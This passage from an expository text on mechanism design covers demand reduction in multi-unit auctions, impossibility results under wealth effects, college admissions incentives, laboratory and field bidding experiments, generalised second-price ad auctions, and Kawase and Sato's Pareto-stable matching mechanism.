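When the gap is zero for every buyer, honesty is an equilibrium strategy in Gul and Stacchetti's ascending auction. The gap is always zero when each buyer wants only one item, but gross substitutes alone do not guarantee this. Gul and Stacchetti also prove that watching how demand changes as prices move in a dynamic auction does not reveal enough information to calculate VCG payments for all gross substitutes preferences. Ausubel's auction can calculate them because its units are identical and each additional unit is worth less to a buyer than the one before.

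### When large markets remove the gain

Gul and Stacchetti also show that the gap disappears if preferences satisfy gross substitutes and one makes enough copies of the whole market. With m items in the original market, m + 1 copies are always enough.

In the two-unit example, two copies of the market are enough to make this lie unprofitable. There are then four units, two buyers like buyer 1 and two like buyer 2. The lowest equilibrium price is still 6, but each larger buyer now displaces two buyers who value a unit at 6, so each has a VCG payment of 12, the same as the equilibrium cost. If one larger buyer asks for only one unit, a buyer who values a unit at 6 gets the other, and the second such buyer still has none. The price therefore stays at 6, and the lie reduces the larger buyer's surplus from 5 to 4.

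When the units are identical, a buyer who would win k units by bidding honestly cannot push the price below the kth-highest losing bid of the other buyers and still win a unit. Reducing demand therefore gains the buyer little when many losing bids lie just below the price.

Having many traders does not ensure this by itself. In the wheat market with one more buyer than bushels, the lowest equilibrium price fell from 100 dollars to 0 when a single buyer withdrew, however large the market was. If the extra demand instead comes from a buyer who wants two bushels, that buyer can ask for only one and pay 100 dollars less for it. Copying the whole market removes the problem because it also multiplies the excess demand.

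### Several goods and wealth effects together

VCG payments ensure that buyers who want several goods cannot gain by lying if their utility is quasi-linear, and the lowest equilibrium prices do the same for buyers who want only one good, even with wealth effects. Kazumura and Serizawa (2016), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi-demand preferences*, prove that under reasonable conditions no efficient rule can prevent gains from lying when buyers may want several goods and have wealth effects.

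The theorem assumes at least two different items and more buyers than items. Buyers may have any classical preferences over single items, including those with wealth effects. Under a multi-item preference, a buyer who holds one item would always be better off with some additional item or items at no extra cost. If even one such preference is also possible, whichever it is, no rule is at once efficient, strategy-proof, individually rational and free of subsidies for losers.

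Kazumura and Serizawa illustrate the proof with three buyers and two items.

- Buyer P has quasi-linear utility and values A at 20, B at 18 and both at 40.
- Buyer Q wants one item. Starting with nothing, Q would pay up to 41 for A or 12 for B. But if Q had B for free, Q would give it up for only 3. This difference is a wealth effect.
- Buyer R has quasi-linear utility, wants one item and values either at 9.

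Suppose a rule met all four conditions.

1. Q must get an item. Otherwise Q would pay 41 for A, which is more than enough to compensate whoever had it. So P gets at most one item.
2. P could pretend to be a single-item buyer. By Morimoto and Serizawa's theorem, the rule would then have to use the lowest equilibrium prices, and P could get A for 9 or B for 10 by choosing a suitable report. P prefers A for 9, so a strategy-proof rule must give P that when P is honest.
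3. Q therefore gets B, for some payment from 0 to 12. Now let P have both items for 29, and give Q 3 instead of an item. P is as well off as before, because B is worth another 20 to P. Q is at least as well off, because Q would accept 3 to give up even a free B. The auctioneer collects 26 from the two of them, having collected at most 21 before. The rule was therefore not efficient.

This proof uses differences between items, and Kazumura and Serizawa left open whether the impossibility also holds when all units are the same. Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2025) found a similar impossibility for identical units in *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money*. VCG meets all four conditions when buyers are quasi-linear and value each further unit the same as the last or very slightly less. But no rule meets them once a buyer may also have even one particular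 preference with wealth effects under which each further unit is worth strictly less, whether wealth raises or lowers that buyer's demand.

If each further unit is worth less than the last, several buyers typically share the units in an efficient allocation, and each might benefit from trading units with another or from lying to get a better quantity. If each further unit is worth at least as much as the last, one buyer typically takes everything, and rules that meet the four conditions exist even with wealth effects. Shinozaki and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Shinozaki that, with two units, efficient and strategy-proof rules become possible again if buyers who get no units may receive money.

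### Colleges and sellers

The problem also arises without prices. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) proved that no procedure that always chooses a stable matching makes honesty a dominant strategy for colleges with several places.

Economists had often treated a college with q places as q separate colleges with one place each. This preserves the stable matchings, but it ignores that one college cares about all q places and can sacrifice one to improve another. Roth and others had assumed that the results about incentives would also carry over.

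In Roth's counterexample, college 1 has two places and the others have one.

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| College 1 | Students 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| College 2 | Students 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| College 3 | Students 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| Student 1 | Colleges 3, 1, 2 |
| Student 2 | Colleges 2, 1, 3 |
| Student 3 | Colleges 1, 3, 2 |
| Student 4 | Colleges 1, 2, 3 |

If everyone is honest, the only stable matching gives every student their first choice, and college 1 gets students 3 and 4. Suppose college 1 claims that only students 2 and 4 are acceptable. Student 3 then goes to college 3, which gives up student 1. College 1 also rejects student 1, so student 1 goes to college 2, which gives up student 2. Student 2 then goes to college 1.

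College 1 now has students 2 and 4, which is better than 3 and 4, and the other two colleges have their first choices. This is the only stable matching for the reported preferences, so every stable procedure must choose it. As in the two-unit auction, everyone on the liar's side strictly prefers the outcome of the lie to their best stable outcome.

Students who each take one place can still safely report their true preferences under the student-optimal procedure. But Kojima (2013), in *Efficient resource allocation under multi-unit demand*, finds that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for students who can take several courses.

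Sellers with several units can gain by lying in the same way under a seller-optimal mechanism. Suppose seller 1 can supply one unit at a cost of 0 and a second at a cost of 3, and seller 2 can supply one unit at a cost of 4. Two buyers each want one unit and value it at 10. The highest equilibrium price is 4, and seller 1 sells both units for a gain of 5. If seller 1 claims to have only one unit, the highest equilibrium price rises to 10, and seller 1 gains 10. In the many-to-many markets that Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor study, buyers can reduce demand and sellers can reduce supply.

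List and Lucking-Reiley cite evidence of similar behaviour in electricity auctions in England and Wales. Wolfram found in 1998 that generators overstated the cost of producing additional electricity in their bids.

### Bidders in the field and the laboratory

To test whether real bidders reduce their demand, List and Lucking-Reiley auctioned 328 sports cards at a trade show in Orlando in 1998. They ran 164 sealed-bid auctions, half with uniform prices and half with VCG payments. In each auction, two people could bid for one or both of two identical cards, and each person took part in only one auction. The results were clearest for the two cards with a book value of about $70.

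| | Average first bid | Average second bid | Auctions in which each bidder won one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors, VCG | $51.82 | $28.82 | 55.9% |
| Collectors, uniform price | $62.35 | $16.62 | 85.3% |
| Dealers, VCG | $49.60 | $41.77 | 23.3% |
| Dealers, uniform price | $62.67 | $30.60 | 86.7% |

Second bids were significantly lower under uniform prices, as the theory predicts. For cards worth about 3 dollars, the differences were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because people do not think hard about strategy when so little is at stake.

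The higher first bids under uniform prices are puzzling because honesty is a dominant strategy for the first card in both formats. They may also explain why revenue did not differ significantly. List and Lucking-Reiley could show that the format changed who won, but they could not measure how much value was lost because they did not know what the cards were worth to each bidder.

Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, avoided this difficulty by assigning values in the laboratory. Two units were for sale. Each subject had a value of v for each unit and competed against three or five computers, each of which bid its true value for one unit.

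To find the best second bid b, Kagel and Levin compare two effects of raising it slightly. The subject may win a second unit, for an extra gain of v − b, or may lose it and pay more for the first. Let F(b) be the probability that a computer's value is below b, and let f(b) be the corresponding density. After a common factor cancels, raising b pays only if

(v − b) f(b) > 1 − F(b).

The computers' values were uniformly distributed between 0 and V = 7.50 dollars. The condition then becomes v > V, which is impossible because the subjects' values came from the same range. So the best second bid is always 0, whatever the subject's value and the number of computers. The average loss from bidding honestly for the second unit shrinks with more rivals, from 37 cents per auction against three computers to 18 cents against five.

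In the main sealed-bid sessions, 61.4% of second bids were more than five cents below value, compared with 11.8% of first bids. Most subjects who reduced their second bid kept it above 0. About a third of subjects regularly bid more than their value for the first unit.

Subjects came much closer to the best strategy in an ascending auction where they could see rivals drop out. They won both units in 1.7% of auctions, compared with 15.3% under sealed bids. Kagel and Levin suggest that the choice is easier to understand in this format. Suppose each unit is worth 90 to a subject, the computers' values go up to 100, and only one computer remains when the price reaches 50. The subject can stop bidding for the second unit now and be sure to gain 40. If they instead keep bidding for both units up to 90, their total gain averages 40 when the computer drops out first and is zero otherwise.

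Goeree, Offerman and Sloof also found that demand reduction was common in laboratory ascending auctions (*Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*).

Ausubel's clinching auction removed much of the demand reduction in Kagel and Levin's experiment. Only 21.2% of second bids were more than five cents below value, not counting units that subjects won. About 85% of subjects earned within 5% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 46.5% in the ascending uniform-price auction and 13.6% in the sealed-bid uniform-price auction. In theory, the clinching auction should also raise more revenue than uniform pricing, but it raised less than the sealed-bid auction, where subjects bid too much for the first unit and reduced their second bids too little.

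## What have these results been used to build?

Demand reduction cannot arise when each buyer gets at most one item. Position auctions for advertisements on search pages are the best-known market of this kind. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) reports that Google's revenue in 2005 was 6.14 billion dollars, over 98% from such auctions. The theory of equilibrium prices explains what Google's auction does, although Google did not derive the auction from it. Economists and computer scientists have also used the theory to design a new procedure for matching people without payments when they are indifferent between some of their options.

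### Selling positions on a search page

Suppose two positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The first auctions of this kind, which began in 1997, charged advertisers their own bid for every click. If advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to beat advertiser 3, advertiser 1 needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position. Advertiser 2 then bids $2.03, advertiser 1 bids $2.04, and so on. The bids never settle, and it pays to invest in software that reacts faster than a rival's. (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, show that bids can settle if the search engine multiplies them by quality scores that vary randomly.)

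In 2002, Google introduced the generalised second-price (GSP) auction. The highest bidder gets the top ad position, the next gets the second, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the next bid below their own. With one position, this is the ordinary second-price auction.

With several positions, bidding honestly is no longer always best. Suppose the two positions get 200 and 199 clicks. If everyone bids honestly, advertiser 1 pays $4 a click for the top position and gains $6 × 200 = $1,200. By bidding $3, advertiser 1 would get the second position, which has almost as many clicks, for $2 a click and gain $8 × 199 = $1,592.

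### Equilibrium prices for positions

Varian (*Position Auctions*, 2005) and Edelman and colleagues independently noticed that this market is an assignment game. With 200 and 100 clicks, the positions have these hourly values.

| | Top position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Advertiser 2 | $800 | $400 |
| Advertiser 3 | $400 | $200 |

In the best assignment, advertiser 1 gets the top position at an hourly price of P, and advertiser 2 gets the second at an hourly price of Q. Advertiser 3 is content with no position if P ≥ 400 and Q ≥ 200. Advertiser 2 is content with the second position if P − Q ≥ 400 and Q ≤ 400. Advertiser 1 is content with the top position if P − Q ≤ 1,000. The lowest equilibrium prices are therefore $600 for the top position and $200 for the second, and the highest are $1,400 and $400.

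The lowest prices are again the VCG payments. Without advertiser 1, advertiser 2 would move up and get another $400 worth of clicks, and advertiser 3 would get the second position, worth $200.

Different bids in the GSP auction lead to different prices. In each row of the table, advertiser 1 bids $10, and no advertiser can gain by changing their bid alone.

| | Advertiser 2 bids | Advertiser 3 bids | Hourly prices | Revenue |
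|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium prices | $3 | $2 | $600 and $200 | $800 |
| Honest bids | $4 | $2 | $800 and $200 | $1,000 |
| Highest equilibrium prices | $7 | $4 | $1,400 and $400 | $1,800 |
| Not a competitive equilibrium | $2 | $0 | $400 and $0 | $400 |

In the last row, advertiser 3 would prefer the second position at its current price of zero. But to get it, advertiser 3 would have to outbid advertiser 2 and pay $2 a click, which would leave no gain. The bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the prices do not clear the market.

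Edelman and colleagues doubt that such bids would last, since advertisers can change them at any time. Advertiser 3 could raise their bid to just under $2 at no cost, which would make advertiser 2 pay more. If advertiser 2 retaliated by bidding slightly less than advertiser 3, the two would swap places and advertiser 3 would be better off. Edelman and colleagues therefore consider only *locally envy-free* equilibria, in which nobody would gain by exchanging bids with the advertiser one position above. They prove that these equilibria always lead to competitive equilibrium prices, and that every competitive equilibrium arises this way if there are more advertisers than positions.

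One locally envy-free equilibrium is best for every advertiser. In it, advertisers pay what they would under VCG, and the search engine earns no more revenue than in any other locally envy-free equilibrium.

Two arguments give reason to expect advertisers to end up at the lowest equilibrium prices. In the first, Varian asks how high advertiser 2 can bid without regretting it if they unexpectedly win the top position. Advertiser 2 now gains $200 an hour. In the top position, they would at worst pay almost their own bid b for each click and gain about (4 − b) × 200 dollars an hour. This equals $200 when b is $3, so they can bid up to $3, which is their bid at the lowest equilibrium prices.

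Edelman and colleagues imagine an English auction in which the price of a click rises and each advertiser's bid is the price at which it drops out. Advertiser 3 drops out at $2. Advertiser 2 can then have the second position for $2 a click, and drops out at $3, when the top position is no longer more attractive than the second. They prove that this auction has only one equilibrium with continuous strategies, and that each participant's gains in it are the same as under VCG. Advertisers do not need to know each other's values in advance.

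Varian compared the theory with 2,425 of Google's auctions from a single day. In a locally envy-free equilibrium, each additional click must cost more as an advertiser moves up the page, since otherwise some advertiser would be buying expensive clicks while passing up cheaper ones. The data fitted this pattern after Varian adjusted the quality scores that Google uses to weight bids, by 5.8% on average. This supports the idea that prices are close to a competitive equilibrium, but not that they are the lowest equilibrium prices. Varian could not observe what a click was worth to each advertiser, and higher equilibrium prices would also have fitted the pattern.

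### Why not ask for honest bids?

A VCG auction would charge the lowest equilibrium prices without advertisers having to study their rivals. By Demange and Gale's theorem, no group of advertisers could all gain by lying about their values, as long as budgets do not constrain them. The GSP auction may lead to the same prices, but even a single advertiser can sometimes gain by lying in it.

*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) recounts that Google seriously considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002. Google decided against it because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP auction, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to bid higher than they were used to. In late 2012, Google introduced an auction close to VCG for ads it places on other websites according to the text of the page. Facebook also used VCG.

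By then, Google was showing advertisements in many different layouts. The best bid under GSP depends on how many clicks each position will bring, which advertisers could not know in advance, but under VCG they need to know only what a click is worth to them.

The search engine doesn't need to predict the clicks either. In the example, it can charge advertiser 1 $4 for every click on the top position and pay them back $2, the difference between the other two bids, for every click on the second position. After an hour, advertiser 1 has paid 200 × 4 − 100 × 2 = $600, the VCG payment.

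### Matching when people are indifferent

Equilibrium prices can also help where nobody pays anything. Suppose three workers need jobs at two firms, and salaries are fixed. Firm A has two tasks and values a group of workers by the best way to assign them to different tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Worker 3 | 5 | 0 |

Firm B has room for one worker. It likes workers 1 and 2 equally and will not hire worker 3. Workers 1 and 2 like both firms equally, while worker 3 prefers B to A.

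The usual approach is to break ties first, perhaps at random, and then let workers apply to firms in order of preference. In this example, which Kawase and Sato use to introduce their mechanism, worker 1's tie is broken in favour of A and worker 2's in favour of B. Firm B rejects worker 3, who then joins worker 1 at A. Firm A gets a value of 5 + 1 = 6. If workers 1 and 2 swapped jobs, A would get 5 + 3 = 8, and everybody else would be as well off as before.

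Both matchings are weakly stable, which means nobody wants to end a match they have, and no firm strictly prefers another group of workers whose new members would all strictly prefer to join the firm. But only the second is Pareto-optimal when we count both workers and firms. A matching with both properties is *Pareto-stable*.

Looking for such swaps after the first matching may let workers gain by lying. In *Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Mechanisms for Two-Sided Matching with Indifferences* (2017), Domaniç, Lam and Plaxton found a procedure in which no single worker can gain this way, but their proof was hard to extend to groups. They solved that problem later the same year in *Group Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Marriage with Indifferences via the Generalized Assignment Game*, using Demange and Gale's theorem.

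### Payments that never change anyone's mind

The theorem does not seem to apply to a market without money, because nothing there can make up for a worse partner, so Demange and Gale's full-range assumption fails.

Domaniç and colleagues get around this with imaginary payments that could compensate for a worse partner in principle but are never large enough. Suppose no firm would ever pay a worker more than 100. Sort each worker's options into tiers, so that the worker is indifferent between options in the same tier, and number the tiers from the bottom up. Now pretend that a payment t from a firm in tier r gives the worker a utility of

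t × λʳ, where λ = 201.

A firm one tier lower must then pay 201 times as much to be equally attractive. If the better firm pays at least 1, the lower-tier firm would have to pay at least 201, which it will never do.

Kawase and Sato extend the one-to-one matching market of Domaniç and colleagues to firms that hire several workers. The workers are sellers with unit supply, and the firms are buyers with quasi-linear utility and gross substitutes valuations. Kawase and Sato express the firms' preferences as whole numbers, scale the numbers up, and add small bonuses to break ties. By Schlegel's theorems, this market has a seller-optimal equilibrium. Kawase and Sato use its assignment of workers to firms as their matching, and no payments are made.

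Three arguments show why this matching has the desired properties.

**It is weakly stable.** Suppose a firm would strictly prefer a different group of workers, and every newcomer would move up at least one tier. Each newcomer is now paid less than λ, so would accept less than 1 from this firm. Kawase and Sato scale the firms' values so that any strict improvement is worth more than all these payments and bonuses together, so the firm would already have hired the group.

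**It is Pareto-optimal for workers and firms together.** In the inefficient matching, worker 1 is at A and worker 2 is at B. Ignoring the scaling and the bonuses, their payments are t₁ and t₂, and each worker is equally happy with the same payment from either firm. Firm B would rather have worker 1 unless t₂ ≤ t₁. Firm A gets 2 more from worker 2 than from worker 1, so it would switch unless t₂ ≥ t₁ + 2. These conditions cannot both hold, so this matching is not an equilibrium. In general, a change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would increase the firms' total profit at the equilibrium payments, which is impossible because every firm has already made its most profitable choice.

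**No group of workers can all gain by lying.** In a seller-optimal equilibrium, every employed worker is paid at least 1. The firms' values are whole numbers, so a payment below 1 could rise slightly, together with any payments linked to it, without changing whom the firms want to hire. A worker in tier r therefore has a utility of at least λʳ but less than λʳ⁺¹. Suppose a group lies and every member gets a job in a higher tier. Each is then paid at least 1 by a firm in tier r + 1 or above, so has a true utility of at least λʳ⁺¹. Every liar would then gain in the imaginary market, which the seller version of Schlegel's Theorem 3 rules out.

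### Finding the matching without the payments

Kawase and Sato's procedure, generalised deferred acceptance, uses only the rankings. It fixes an order of firms and an order of workers before anyone reports, and then repeats these steps:

1. All workers without a job move down to their next tier of acceptable firms, starting with their favourites. Workers with a job stay in their current tier but may change firms within it.
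2. Consider every matching in which workers are either employed in their current tier or unemployed. The first firm keeps only the matchings it likes best, the second firm keeps its favourites among those, and so on.
3. The workers then choose in the same way, which in effect means that each avoids unemployment if possible. A fixed rule settles any remaining ties.

The procedure ends when no unemployed worker has another acceptable tier. In the example, with firm A first, it takes two rounds.

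| Round | Workers 1 and 2 can work at | Worker 3 can work at | Firm A's favourites | Firm B then chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | B | Workers 1 and 2 (value 7) | Nobody |
| 2 | A or B | A | Workers 2 and 3, with or without worker 1 (value 8) | Worker 1 |

Worker 1 moves from A to B in the second round, despite being indifferent between the two firms. Ordinary deferred acceptance cannot make this move once it has broken worker 1's tie in favour of A.

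Each round corresponds to a version of the imaginary market in which some workers value unemployment more. Workers who have a lower tier left to try value unemployment at half the utility of a payment of 1 in their current tier, so they accept a job in that tier but refuse anything lower. If they remain unemployed, they move down and value unemployment less. Kawase and Sato prove that this reduction never increases anyone's utility in the seller-optimal equilibrium, so nobody can return to a tier they have left. Restoring the original values of unemployment at the end does not change the seller-optimal matching.

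### Which firms the mechanism covers

Domaniç and colleagues also covered colleges that admit several students, as long as each college's preferences follow from a ranking of individual students. Firm A's preferences don't follow from such a ranking, because it prefers worker 1 to worker 2 if it can hire only one, but prefers workers 2 and 3 to workers 1 and 3. Kawase and Sato's mechanism covers any firm whose complete ranking of groups can be represented by a gross substitutes valuation. This includes many firms with different tasks, quotas for types of workers, or positions reserved for certain groups.

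The mechanism also assumes that firms' preferences are public. This is reasonable for a school whose admission rules are set out in law, but less so for a private employer. If firms had to report their preferences, those with several positions could gain by lying, as in Roth's college example.

The mechanism also doesn't always choose the weakly stable matching that workers like best. Suppose a firm with one position prefers worker 2 to worker 1. Worker 1 wants the job, and worker 2 is indifferent between taking it and staying unemployed. The mechanism gives the job to worker 2, although giving it to worker 1 would also be weakly stable and would help worker 1 without hurting worker 2. Erdil and Ergin showed in 2008 that every strategy-proof mechanism that always selects a weakly stable matching must sometimes pass over another weakly stable matching that would help some workers and hurt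 none.

Finally, it is not enough for a firm's choices to match those of a firm with gross substitutes preferences. Kawase and Sato give an example with four workers. Firm B values each worker at 1, gets an extra 2 from hiring worker 1 and an extra 3 from hiring workers 3 and 4 together, and cannot hire both 1 and 2. B hires whichever of workers 3 and 4 are available, plus worker 1, or worker 2 if worker 1 is unavailable. Without the extra 3 for hiring workers 3 and 4 together, B would make the same choices, and its preferences would satisfy gross substitutes.

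But the procedure can require B to compare groups that this rule doesn't cover. In the last round, firm A's choice leaves B with either workers 3 and 4, worth 5, or workers 1 and 3, worth 4. Firm B takes 3 and 4, whereas without the bonus it would take 1 and 3. Worker 2 ends up at A but prefers B, and B would like to add worker 2 to its group. The matching is therefore unstable, even though this market has a Pareto-stable one. Kawase and Sato leave open whether another mechanism could offer similar guarantees using only information from firms' choices.
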